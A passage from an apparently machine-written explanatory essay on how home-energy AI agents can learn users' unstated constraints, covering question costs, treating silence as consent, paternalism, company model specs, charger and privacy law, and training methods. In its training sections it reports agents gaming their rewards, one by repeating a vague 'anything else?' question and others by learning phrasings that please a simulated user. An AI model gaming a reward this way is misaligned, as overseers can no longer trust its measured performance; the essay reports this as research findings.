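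The household agent could ask, "You've cancelled the midnight charge on the last three Thursdays. What happens on Thursdays?" A resident can answer this more easily than a general request for constraints, and it is less leading than "Do you prefer to charge at 6?", which invites a yes from someone who has no choice. Weiner and colleagues did not compare wordings, so their results are stronger evidence for following up a warning sign than for this way of asking.

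Some warning signs are false alarms. A resident may have cancelled on those Thursdays because of a television programme about power cuts. An agent should therefore ask before changing its plans and let the resident say "no particular reason".

Hints can also come from conversation. The specialists interviewed for *On paper it was a surgical success* often noticed hints in what patients said, but their biggest difficulty in communication was following up on them adequately. They also mentioned only five of the twelve areas of life in the researchers' model. Weiner and colleagues list ten areas, including money, competing responsibilities, social support and access to care. A similar list could help an agent think of constraints it would otherwise miss, as long as the agent used it to form hypotheses and did not read it out to the user.

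### When the user has no ready answer

All of these questions work best when users know the answer or can recognise it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that users often have no answer yet and need the agent's help to form one. Someone buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, so asking which depth they want is useless.

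Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories of features from economics. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience* feature, they need to see examples first. For a *credence* feature, such as the difference between two unfamiliar fabrics, they need an explanation. Which category a feature belongs to depends partly on what the person already knows.

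To test this, they asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This is modest evidence that the help worked, because any written preference counted and no comparison group was asked the same question twice without help.

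They also built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, films and books to simulated users. A simulated user can judge a feature only after the agent has introduced it in a suitable way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all of the user's preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out over five turns, the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because the simulated users could not answer certain questions however well the agent phrased them. But the models also relied heavily on questions when the users needed something else. GPT-5.2, for example, asked a median of nine questions.

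Constraints differ from preferences here, because the car leaves at 11 whether or not anyone has discussed it. But the user may come to realize during the conversation that a fact matters. The night worker knows the departure time, so a direct question is enough. The uniform's deadline is closer to an experience feature, because the residents are more likely to notice it when they see a concrete timetable than to name it when asked.

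Users need an explanation before they can identify some constraints. Someone with a medical device at home may not know whether its backup battery would last through a two-hour power reduction, so they may guess if the agent asks "Can the device be off for two hours?" The agent should first explain what would happen to the power supply, then help the user find the battery's running time in the manual or from the supplier. If the user says "I think so" before they have that figure, the agent should treat the question as unanswered.

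Examples and explanations also give the agent more influence over the answer. If it shows the residents only schedules that start after midnight, they may pick the least bad one and never learn that 9 p.m. was possible. CoShop could not detect this steering because each simulated user had a fixed item in mind. A household agent can reduce the risk by always including the current schedule as an option and stating how much each alternative would save.

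## Acting when the constraint stays unknown

Even a well-chosen question can leave the agent without the fact it needs. The night worker may be asleep, may not want to answer, or may say "that's fine" to end the conversation. The agent still has to choose when to start charging the car.

### Why people keep quiet

Someone who puts off a bill because their account is empty may prefer to look forgetful. If an agent asks why they didn't pay early to get the discount, they have to admit they are short of money, make something up or ignore the message. People who depend on a medical device at home also worry about who else will read their answer. A company may store it for years, and the user can't tell whether an insurer or a landlord will ever see it.

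An honest answer can also cost people money. Shops often ask staff for "open availability", meaning they will work any shift, and managers tend to give more hours to people who can fill any gap. Suppose two cashiers earn $16 an hour. One ticks every box on the availability form and gets 30 hours a week. The other rules out evenings because of a child and gets 18, which is $192 a week less. After a month, the second cashier may tick the evening boxes too and hope to swap any evening shifts. The scheduling software now has false information, and when the cashier misses a Thursday evening shift, the manager concludes that the cashier is unreliable. About half of the part-timers in the Gap trial wanted more hours, so this pressure is probably common.

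Seattle forbids large retail and food-service employers from retaliating against staff who ask for limits on their schedules. That protects staff from open punishment, but it is hard to prove that a manager who gave spare shifts to someone else was retaliating. A cashier who is reluctant to tell the employer's scheduling agent about a child might readily tell their own calendar agent, because it doesn't assign shifts. An agent can get more honest answers by truthfully explaining, before it asks, who will see the reply and what will happen as a result.

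Some users would gladly share a relevant fact but don't know it matters. For example, an older relative's alarm pendant may call for help through the home's internet router. If the agent asks whether it may switch off the router and other idle electronics overnight, the resident may agree because nobody told them how the pendant works. Promising confidentiality would not help, but explaining plainly what stops working when the router is off might.

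### Users who claim too much

People sometimes overstate a constraint to get something. Residents of the shared household have little reason to, because the household pays for it. A resident who insists that the car must be full by 8 p.m., when 11 p.m. would do, gives up the $1.50 a night that starting to charge at 9 p.m. would save.

The agent can usually act on such claims even if many are false. Suppose 100 users say that midnight charging is impossible. If the agent starts charging at 9 p.m. instead, each user who was exaggerating loses a dollar of savings. If it waits until midnight anyway, each user who was telling the truth needs a $60 taxi. Waiting saves users money overall only if more than 98 of the 100 are exaggerating.

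Overstatement is a bigger problem when it harms someone else. Imagine that the hospital car park has two chargers for five night-shift drivers, and its software charges the car with the earliest deadline first. A driver who leaves at 7 a.m. can get ahead by entering 3 a.m., while a colleague who entered the true time waits. Once a few drivers do this, the others have to do the same, and the entered deadlines no longer show which cars need charging first.

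The hospital could demand proof, but that would force honest people to reveal what they wanted to keep private, and it would favour people who are good at paperwork. It could charge $2 for an early slot, which might deter drivers who only want convenience, while those who would otherwise lose a day's pay would accept it. But $2 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. A quota seems fairer. If each driver gets two early slots a week without having to explain them, most will save them for the nights when they need them most. Someone who has to leave early every night would need an exception, so the hospital would have to ask only a few people for evidence.

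### What silence does to the calculation

The original calculation for the car assumed that everyone answered truthfully. With a gain of 2, a loss of 30 and a question costing 0.5, asking was best when the chance p of a constraint was between about 1.7% and 75%. Now let a share s of constrained users raise no objection, and let the agent take that as permission. Asking a household that is free to wait is still worth 1.5. Asking a constrained one costs 0.5 for the question and, in a share s of cases, another 30 for the stranded driver. On average, asking is worth

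$$1.5(1-p) - (0.5 + 30s)\,p = 1.5 - (2 + 30s)\,p$$

Moving the charge without asking is worth 2 − 32p, as before, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Asking is better than both when

$$\frac{1}{60(1-s)} < p < \frac{1.5}{2 + 30s}$$

| Constrained users who say nothing | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% and 75% |
| 10% | 1.9% and 30% |
| 25% | 2.2% and 16% |
| 50% | 3.3% and 8.8% |
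| 73% or more | Never |

If half of constrained users say nothing, the agent should leave the charge alone whenever the chance of a constraint is above 8.8%. At the 20% prior used earlier, asking would lose an average of 1.9 and moving the charge without asking would lose 4.4. If only one constrained user in ten says nothing, the threshold is 30%, compared with 75% when they all speak up.

Much of the damage comes from treating silence as a yes. If the agent moves the charge only after an explicit yes, a constrained user who ignores the message keeps the 6 p.m. start and gets to work. The drawback is that unconstrained users ignore messages too. If 40% of them never reply, asking is best between about 4.2% and 58%, still far wider than the range of 3.3% to 8.8%.

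An explicit yes doesn't protect users who say it when they mean no. A worker with a secret second job might say "fine" because refusing seems likely to prompt a follow-up question, and then the figures in the table apply again. Users need a way to refuse without being asked why.

### Taking no for an answer

The agent can treat "that won't work" as a complete answer. In the household, it would drop midnight and keep the 6 p.m. start. This might lose a saving if the resident had misread "12 a.m." as noon, so the agent can repeat the plan when it confirms the refusal: "I won't wait until midnight tonight. The car will charge at 6 p.m. as usual." This gives a resident who misread the time a chance to notice, without asking them to explain the refusal.

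If the agent needs more information, it should ask which options are possible rather than why the others aren't. An agent that schedules car charging could ask whether the car needs to be full by 8 p.m., by 11 p.m. or by morning. A user who works nights at a hospital can choose 11 p.m. without mentioning the job. This only partly protects privacy, since anyone who sees months of 11 p.m. deadlines could guess that the user works nights. The agent also doesn't learn that the deadline disappears on nights off, as it would have if the user had explained the reason. It can recover most of that information by asking whether the deadline applies every night.

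A worker who refuses midnight might still accept 9 p.m., which would keep $1.50 of the $2.50 saving. The agent should therefore offer an alternative well away from midnight, because working backwards through 11:30, 11 and 10:30 would annoy the worker three times before reaching anything useful. If nobody replies, 9 p.m. is still a better guess than midnight, because it suits any household whose car leaves after about half past ten. An agent that can't learn a constraint can still choose a plan that would satisfy many possible ones. But 9 p.m. would strand someone who leaves at 8, so the agent should keep the existing schedule when a mistake would be serious.

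Once a user has refused an option, the agent should not suggest it again until something relevant has changed, such as the price or the user's own request. An extra ten cents in savings is too small a change to justify asking again. Repeated suggestions irritate the user and, more seriously, can produce a yes the user doesn't mean. If a constrained user has a 5% chance of giving in or tapping the wrong button each time, twenty suggestions produce at least one yes 64% of the time, and an agent that stops asking at the first yes will act on it.

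### Trials, overrides and memory

The usual advice for acting under uncertainty is to take reversible steps and run short trials, but it is easy to misjudge what can be reversed. The agent can change the midnight charging time until midnight. For the night worker, the plan becomes irreversible at about 9:30, when it is too late to fill the battery by 11. Because reversibility depends on the user's deadline, which the agent may not know, the agent should send any warning about the new time when the car is plugged in at 6.

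A trial also tests only the nights it covers. If the worker has shifts on four nights out of seven, a trial on one random night has a 43% chance of falling on a night off and appearing to succeed. Trials on three different, randomly chosen nights would all miss the shifts only 3% of the time, but a trial that fell on a shift night would reveal the constraint by stranding the driver.

A dry run avoids this. For a week, the agent charges the car at 6 p.m. as before and tells both residents each evening what the new plan would have done, for example that the battery would have been full at 1:30 a.m. On the first work night, the worker is likely to see the problem. The household gives up at most $17.50 in savings that week, while one missed shift would cost $180.

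Residents should be able to override the agent with a switch on the charger that works without a phone or password, so anyone beside the car can use it. The override should hold until the car leaves, since an agent that restores its own schedule an hour later has ignored it. Customers in Xcel's thermostat lockout could not override their thermostats on an afternoon when they badly needed to. But an override helps only people who learn of a change in time to reverse it, so the agent cannot rely on it alone when the night worker's phone is in a locker.

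The agent should remember a limit so that nobody has to repeat it, and set a date to review it because work schedules change. If the worker moves to day shifts, keeping the 11 p.m. deadline costs the household about a dollar a night, the difference between charging at 9 p.m. and at midnight. A review every three months keeps that loss to about $90. When the review date arrives, the deadline should stay in force until somebody answers. Otherwise the agent would again be treating silence as consent. The agent should ask "Should I keep the 11 p.m. deadline?", which is easy to answer, rather than "Do you still need the breathing machine?", because the person who used the machine may have just died.

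### The case against caution

An agent that follows these rules will sometimes miss chances to save users money. The Ontario thermostat trial found savings with very little discomfort for most households, and drivers on the AI-managed charging tariff rarely overrode it. If the agent stopped changing the schedule every time a user didn't reply, many people would lose a benefit to protect a few.

This is a good argument against being equally cautious about everything. If the harm from washing the towels at the wrong hour is 1 instead of 30, the agent should wash them at night unless a constraint is more likely than not. It also shouldn't ask about trivial matters. It can state an assumption, such as that washing the towels at 1 a.m. is fine, and let the residents correct it. With the car, the agent can ask once and use the answer for months. These measures reduce needless questions but don't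 eliminate them. The trials of thermostats and managed charging did not compare such rules with one another, so for now the case for using them in a home rests mainly on arithmetic and on evidence from related problems.

Others object that some users want to be pushed. Text reminders did reduce the share of defendants jailed for missing court dates, and people who install an exercise app may be disappointed if it stops reminding them after one refusal. An agent can let users choose in advance how hard it should push, for example by asking for three reminders before a run. It should still accept "not today", because the person who asked for reminders in January may have the flu in March. The evidence for reminders also doesn't justify acting on someone's behalf. A defendant who can't get to court can ignore a text, but a tenant has to pay the overdraft fee if an agent moves the rent money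 into savings.

*Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains a useful test for when it is justified. Mill imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, an official may pull them back, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. If there is time and the danger is uncertain, the official should warn them and let them decide.

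The household agent nearly always has time to warn the residents. If the resident with the office job asks for midnight charging on a Thursday, and the agent remembers an 11 p.m. deadline on Thursdays, it should mention the deadline before changing anything. If both residents then confirm they want midnight charging, the agent should make the change, even if it suspects they will regret it.

Caution also becomes paternalistic when an agent guesses from someone's age, income or disability that they cannot manage something. Suppose a quarter of older customers can't shift their electricity use. If an agent stops offering savings to older customers, it protects 25 in 100 but takes a choice away from the other 75. Group averages are also unreliable guides to who is constrained. In the time-of-use study in the American southwest, low-income households had smaller bill increases than households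 outside the vulnerable groups, and the vaccination reminders worked better in poorer neighbourhoods. An agent is safer offering everyone the same options and the same easy way to state a limit. Asking only disabled users extra questions would avoid some mistakes, but it would single them out and make them answer more questions than everybody else to get the same service.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

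OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI published a reorganized edition on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that as models take more consequential actions, they have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

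Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new edition's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and consider the circumstances of the people affected. In the household, those people would include the night worker, even if only the other resident gives the agent instructions.

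Newsroom America also describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. This guidance is helpful, but it needs care when users have constraints, because an agent that remembers fifty charges at 6 p.m. could easily record a preference for 6 p.m. that the user doesn't have.

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave detailed instructions on assumptions and autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 instructions are therefore probably a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its current wording.

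The rules on clarification were close to the value-of-information calculation. Models were to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, look for the answer in context or trusted sources before asking, and state minor assumptions so that the user could correct them. The rules on autonomy, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to September 2025, required an agreed scope covering what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. The agent had to stay within that scope even if exceeding it seemed to be in the user's interest.

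OpenAI also told models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and to use backups and dry runs before actions that aren't. For example, if a user asked the model to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead.

Other defaults in the 2025 edition would also have served the night worker badly. Models were supposed to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being". That is sensible for preferences, but the average household doesn't need its car at 11 p.m., and constraints matter most for people who differ from the average. Models also didn't have to seek approval for steps that were logically necessary to a request, and an agent told to cut the electricity bill might count the midnight charge as such a step. The advice to be careful when a user's goals are unclear wouldn't apply, because the goal here is clear.

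One of the edition's worked examples shows how easily concern can become paternalism. A user who is quitting the next day asks for help with a resignation letter, and the approved reply delays the letter to remind them that they are saving for a home. The reminder is useful if the user has forgotten that goal, but a user leaving because of harassment or illness now has to explain themselves or ask again. The model could have written the letter and mentioned the savings in a sentence below it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples in the 2026 edition have answers so obvious that they teach little about hard cases.

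### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) is less rule-like. It asks Anthropic's model Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The Decoder quotes its instruction to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them." This instruction supports accepting a user's unexplained refusal and counts against withholding an offer because a user is old or poor.

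Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make choices that people can see and undo. It should take special care just before destructive actions, when a pause is usually most worthwhile.

This last piece of advice would fail in the household if applied too literally. The agent would pause just before acting, at 11:59 p.m., when the car should have been gone for an hour. It should pause by 9:30 at the latest, before the user's last workable alternative expires. Waiting can therefore be as irreversible as acting, and an agent that considers only the dangers of its own actions would miss this.

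Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, and a model may not behave that way. The online version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

### The right to override a charger

British law gives drivers some of this protection whatever software they use. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, most of which took effect in June 2022, cover most new home and workplace charge points sold in Great Britain. Each charge point must come with preset charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. The owner must be able to change or remove those hours at first use and later. It must also be possible to override them for a single charge, and to override demand response.

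The shared car shows why the right to override matters. Under the preset hours, a car plugged in at 6 p.m. would start charging at 10 and have only about 70% of its usual charge by 11. The regulations still allow the preset because it suits most drivers and reduces strain on the grid. But a household it doesn't suit can remove it in a few minutes without telling anyone why.

These duties fall on whoever sells the charge point. An agent that controls the charger over the internet could restore its own schedule ten minutes after a resident cancelled it, and the charge point would still comply. The law only guarantees that the override exists, so the agent's developer has to make sure that the agent respects it.

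### Storing the limit without the reason

Data-protection law gives developers another reason to record what a user can do but not why. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart require companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Both also treat health data as a special category, which companies may process only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. An agent can plan around the note "Keep the bedroom sockets on overnight." Adding "Uses a ventilator at night" would contribute almost nothing to the plan, and the stricter rules for health data would then apply.

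Those rules may still apply to a record that leaves out the diagnosis. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that customers' online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies were health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription, because the orders allowed conclusions about someone's health. If a company works out from its customers' socket settings who has a ventilator, that could well be health data too. It is unclear how far the ruling applies to ordinary household settings, so a developer would be wise not to draw such inferences at all.

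Consent is also harder to obtain in a shared home. One resident can't normally give explicit consent for another adult's health data, so the person who sets up the agent shouldn't enter a partner's condition. Entering only a limit, such as "full by 11 p.m." or "leave these sockets on", avoids most of this difficulty because either resident can do it.

HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually not consumer apps. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further and covers health information that a company infers from other data. Users elsewhere may have much less protection, so they have good reason to be guarded when an agent asks about their health.

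Sometimes a user benefits from telling the right organisation the reason for a constraint. Britain's energy suppliers and network operators keep a Priority Services Register for customers who need extra help, including people who rely on medical equipment. Registered customers get advance notice of planned power cuts and priority support in an emergency, which an agent cannot provide. If a resident asks an agent never to switch off certain sockets, the agent can mention the register once and explain how to join. The resident can then decide whether to tell the network operator about any medical equipment, without having to tell the agent.

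## Training agents to find and respect constraints

A company can tell an agent to ask before acting and to accept a refusal, but how reliably the agent does so depends largely on what its training rewarded. REVOIR, from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, needs no extra training because it works out the value of each question just before the agent acts. Much other recent work trains agents with *user simulators*, which are language models that play users with hidden facts.

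### Why training can discourage questions

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies. Suppose the residents of the shared household ask for a lower bill. One reply is a finished timetable that saves $3.50 a night, and the other asks whether anyone needs the car before morning. A rater will probably prefer the timetable, because the question doesn't lower the bill by itself and the rater can't see whether someone will need the car at 11 p.m.

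Training a model on examples of good questions may not teach it to ask them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on conversations that included clarifying questions. The models became better at answering questions about financial tables, but they asked for clarification in none of 1,952 test cases, although about 16% of such questions are ambiguous. A model that was only prompted to choose between asking and answering also did badly, asking for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

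Simulated users can make the problem worse. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are almost always cooperative and state every detail. If a simulated resident always mentions the 11 p.m. departure unprompted, the agent gains nothing by asking about it and learns not to ask.

### From judging replies to judging outcomes

The first remedies changed the training criterion. STaR-GATE (2024) let a model question simulated users, then fine-tuned it on the conversations that led to the best answers. Because it kept or discarded whole conversations, it didn't identify which question had helped.

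*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) kept the comparisons but moved the judgement to later in the conversation. Raters answered each clarifying question, then judged whether the resulting output matched what they had meant. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, the direct answer ranked higher, which discouraged needless questions. CollabLLM (2025) simulated how a conversation would continue after each reply and rewarded the reply for its effect on the task, the efficiency of the exchange and the user's engagement.

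Newer methods mostly use reinforcement learning on complete conversations. The agent talks to a simulated user many times, acts, and receives a reward for the result. The 2026 methods differ mainly in how they divide that reward among the turns, how they limit questions, and how the simulated user behaves.

### One training loop

Training of this kind needs facts that the simulated user knows and the agent doesn't. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) create these facts in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* by splitting a complete description of what a user wants into separate details and hiding some of them. A language model then rewrites the remaining details as a natural request. The simulated user can see every detail but reveals a hidden one only when the agent asks about it.

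A developer could do the same for the household. The full description says that the residents want a lower bill and that the car leaves at 11 p.m. The agent sees only "Please cut our electricity bill." It can ask questions, and then it chooses a charging time. The training program, which knows about the departure, calculates the reward:

$$R = U(\theta, a) - c\,n$$

As before, U is the benefit of action a given the hidden fact θ, and c is the penalty for each question. The number of questions is n. With the earlier numbers, successfully moving the charging to midnight adds 2, stranding the driver subtracts 30, and each question subtracts 0.5. Charging at 9 p.m. adds 1.2, in proportion to its smaller saving.

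Because the agent's choices vary, the program runs the same request several times and compares each reward with the group's average. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. Here the average reward for the four conversations is −14.95.

| What the agent does | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the charge to midnight | −30 | −15.05 |
| Asks if anyone needs the car before morning, then charges at 9 p.m. | 0.7 | +15.65 |
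| Asks what make the charger is, then moves the charge to midnight | −30.5 | −15.55 |
| Leaves the charge at 6 p.m. | 0 | +14.95 |

The program then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in the second and fourth conversations and less likely to repeat those in the other two. Doing nothing scores almost as well as asking, so an agent that practised only on this household might learn never to change anything. It also needs to practise on households where the car stays home all night. If 20% of the practice households have the 11 p.m. departure, always asking scores 1.34 on average, more than either doing nothing or moving the charge without asking.

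If only 1% of practice households include a night worker, moving the charge without asking earns slightly more reward than asking, so the agent would learn not to ask. The developer's choice of practice households therefore acts as the agent's prior. A training set drawn from typical households may contain too few night workers for the agent to learn about them.

### Giving credit to the question

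Plain GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If the agent asks what make the charger is, then asks about the morning and charges at 9 p.m., training makes both questions more likely, even though the first was useless. Over many conversations, the useless question tends to become less common because asking it lowers the reward by 0.5, but this signal is weak and slow compared with a possible loss of 30.

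Li and colleagues add a reward for each question. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply removed:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without reply})$$

Here y* is the correct answer, which in the household example would be the 9 p.m. start. If the reply about the morning raises its probability from 5% to 30%, the gain is log 6, or about 1.79. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.54. A reply about the make of the charger would leave the probability at 5%, so the reward would be zero. A fixed copy of the model does the scoring because the scale would change during training if the model scored its own questions.

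An agent that never asks can't learn from this reward, so Li and colleagues add a second one at the end of the conversation. The agent gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one. On the financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked for clarification on far fewer of the ambiguous questions.

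Information gain can favour pointless questions, as in the earlier example about the driver's employer. This version largely avoids that because it measures progress towards the right answer, not how much the agent learns about the user. But it doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer would do. A question about towels that raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 30% gets the same score, 0.54, as the question about the car.

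### Learning to ask "anything else?"

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward and found that an agent could exploit it. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent. The reward was how much the user's answer raised the average log-probability of the words or word fragments in the user's true goal. In one example, a shopper wants to exchange sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking whether the shopper still wants the exchange scores −0.05, because the answer adds nothing. Asking how they want to pay scores 0.65, because the answer reveals the gift card.

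In early experiments, the simulated shopper revealed the next part of the hidden goal when the model asked whether there was any additional information. The model soon learned to repeat this vague question, which earned high rewards without requiring it to work out what was missing.

Deng and colleagues stopped this by training the model with a stricter simulator, which answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and gave information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. They then tested the model with the ordinary, more helpful simulator. Across five agents, the trained model raised average task success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked an average of 1.2 questions per task. The gain is modest, and the airline half of the test had only 50 tasks, so a difference of a few points there represents one or two tasks.

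They also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good, but a well-written question can still fail to get the missing fact. With one agent, this version did as well as their own method on retail tasks, but its success rate on airline tasks was 8%, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked.

In the stricter simulator, users always brush off open questions, so the agent will learn not to ask them. But a real night worker might well mention the shift if asked "Is there anything I should know?" A more realistic simulator would have users answer open questions about as often as people do, so that the agent learns to ask one when it has no better question.

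Agents can also exploit the habits of a particular user simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this user-simulator hacking and gives the example of an agent that learns which phrasings get favourable replies from the language model that simulates the user in training. The agent's training reward rises while its real ability declines. Training with more varied simulators reduced the problem.

### Practising on users who leave things out

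An obvious remedy is to train agents with less informative users. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing each sentence in a simulated user's replies with the word "inaudible", with a probability of 20% or 40%. The simulated user had no indication that anything was missing, so it behaved like a person who believes they have been clear. Its goals and knowledge stayed the same, so any fall in success came from the lost sentences.

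They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on the benchmarks τ²-bench, which involves retail customer service, and ToolWOZ, which involves booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table shows how often the larger model completed its task.

| Training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
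| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Users who said everything | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Users with 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

The agent trained with fully informative users lost 12.7 points on one benchmark and 10.9 on the other when its users became less informative. Training with masked users didn't reliably help. Bao and colleagues also tried mixing masking levels and increasing masking gradually. The best of these results on masked ToolWOZ users was about 3 points above that of the agent trained with fully informative users, but repeated runs of a single method differed by as much as 6.1 points.

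Asking more questions didn't help either. When a prompt warned that replies might be incomplete, the agent asked questions five times as often after a masked reply. Success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one, both within the noise.

To find out why, Bao and colleagues took 150 unfinished ToolWOZ conversations, each at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking the user once recovered 41% of this gain, while asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%. A later check found that only 105 of the conversations had actually lost a booking detail. In those, asking once recovered 25% of the gain.

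Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered only 14% of the gain, so the agent also has to know which missing detail matters for its next step and what to do about it. Bao and colleagues tried giving the agent a bonus for asking about missing information, but the bonus rarely changed how conversations ranked, and the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

### Need, gap and fill

Their solution is to compare individual turns instead of whole conversations. Before every action, the agent writes a short note that the user can't see. The note records what the task needs, what is still missing (the gap), and what the agent has tried in order to fill it. The training program uses these notes to find turns in different conversations where the agent was in the same situation, then compares what happened next:

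$$A_{\text{turn}} = A_{\text{conversation}} + \frac{G - \bar{G}}{\sigma}$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO credit for the whole conversation. G is the final reward, discounted by 5% for each turn taken to reach it, and Ḡ is the average of G across turns in the same situation. σ is the standard deviation of rewards across conversations on that task.

In a worked example, an agent attempts the same restaurant booking eight times and succeeds four times. Each success earns a credit of 1 and each failure −1, and σ is 0.5. In three of the conversations, the agent reaches a point where it knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. In two of these it asks for the day and later makes the booking, and in the third it tries to book without the day and eventually fails. Ḡ is 0.544, so the turn where the agent didn't ask gets −1 − 0.544/0.5, or −2.09. The two turns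 where it asked each get more than 1, and the one in the conversation that finished sooner gets the higher credit.

With 40% of sentences masked, the larger model scored 81.5% on ToolWOZ with this method and 74.8% with plain GRPO. The smaller model scored 76.8% with the method and 72.0% with GRPO. When trained only with fully informative users, the larger model still completed 80.8% of tasks with masked users, compared with 74.6% under GRPO. Better credit assignment therefore helped the agent more than training with masked users did. On τ²-bench, the method beat the best alternative by only one point with the larger model, which could be chance.

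The benefit seems to come from comparing turns rather than from the notes themselves. When the smaller model wrote the same notes but the training didn't use them to compare turns, it completed only 60.1% of masked ToolWOZ tasks. The notes don't have to be accurate, as long as the agent writes the same thing in the same situation. But the method needed a short preliminary round of training on 33 of the model's own successful conversations. Without it, the smaller model did worse than with plain GRPO. Developers also have to decide by hand, for each kind of task, which parts of a note determine whether two situations count as the same.

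The night worker is a harder case than these masked users. In the experiment, the user had stated the fact, and the word "inaudible" marked where it was missing. The household's request has no such marker, and Bao and colleagues leave silent omissions to future work. A booking also has a known list of required details, but no standard form for cutting a bill includes who works nights.

Bao and colleagues found that training with fully informative users made a model more likely to act without seeing confirmation. When masking removed a customer's "yes", the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the final records were correct, and the users in training nearly always meant yes. An agent with this habit would treat the night worker's silence as permission.

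### Limiting the number of questions

A developer who sets a cost for each question has to guess a number. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, instead set a budget, which is the average number of questions an agent may ask per task, and let the training find the cost. After each batch of conversations, it updates the cost λ (lambda):

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + 0.1\,(\bar{q} - d)\right)$$

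Here q̄ is the average number of questions in the batch and d is the budget. The penalty for each question rises when q̄ is above d and falls when it is below. The method counts each separate question, so the agent can't get around the budget by putting three in one message.

Researchers trained a coding model on programming tasks with vague, contradictory or incomplete instructions. Before training, its programs passed 69% of the tests on average, and it asked 0.86 questions per task. After training with a budget of 0.75 questions per task, it asked 0.72 to 0.78, and its pass rate rose by 5.8 to 7.1 percentage points across two runs. It also asked more often about tasks with several defects. Training with budgets of 0.25 or less made the model worse than before, while budgets above 1 brought no further gain. Some of the improvement came from better programming, because the training rewarded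 working code as well as useful questions.

Pranav M R and colleagues limited questions differently. Their agent, which helps people describe a picture they want, could ask one question for each hidden detail. Training raised the share of hidden details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the gain came from the questions. If it could choose when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less.

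They also trained a version with impatient users, who could stop answering at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users. As with masked replies, training with difficult users didn't by itself produce an agent that served them better.

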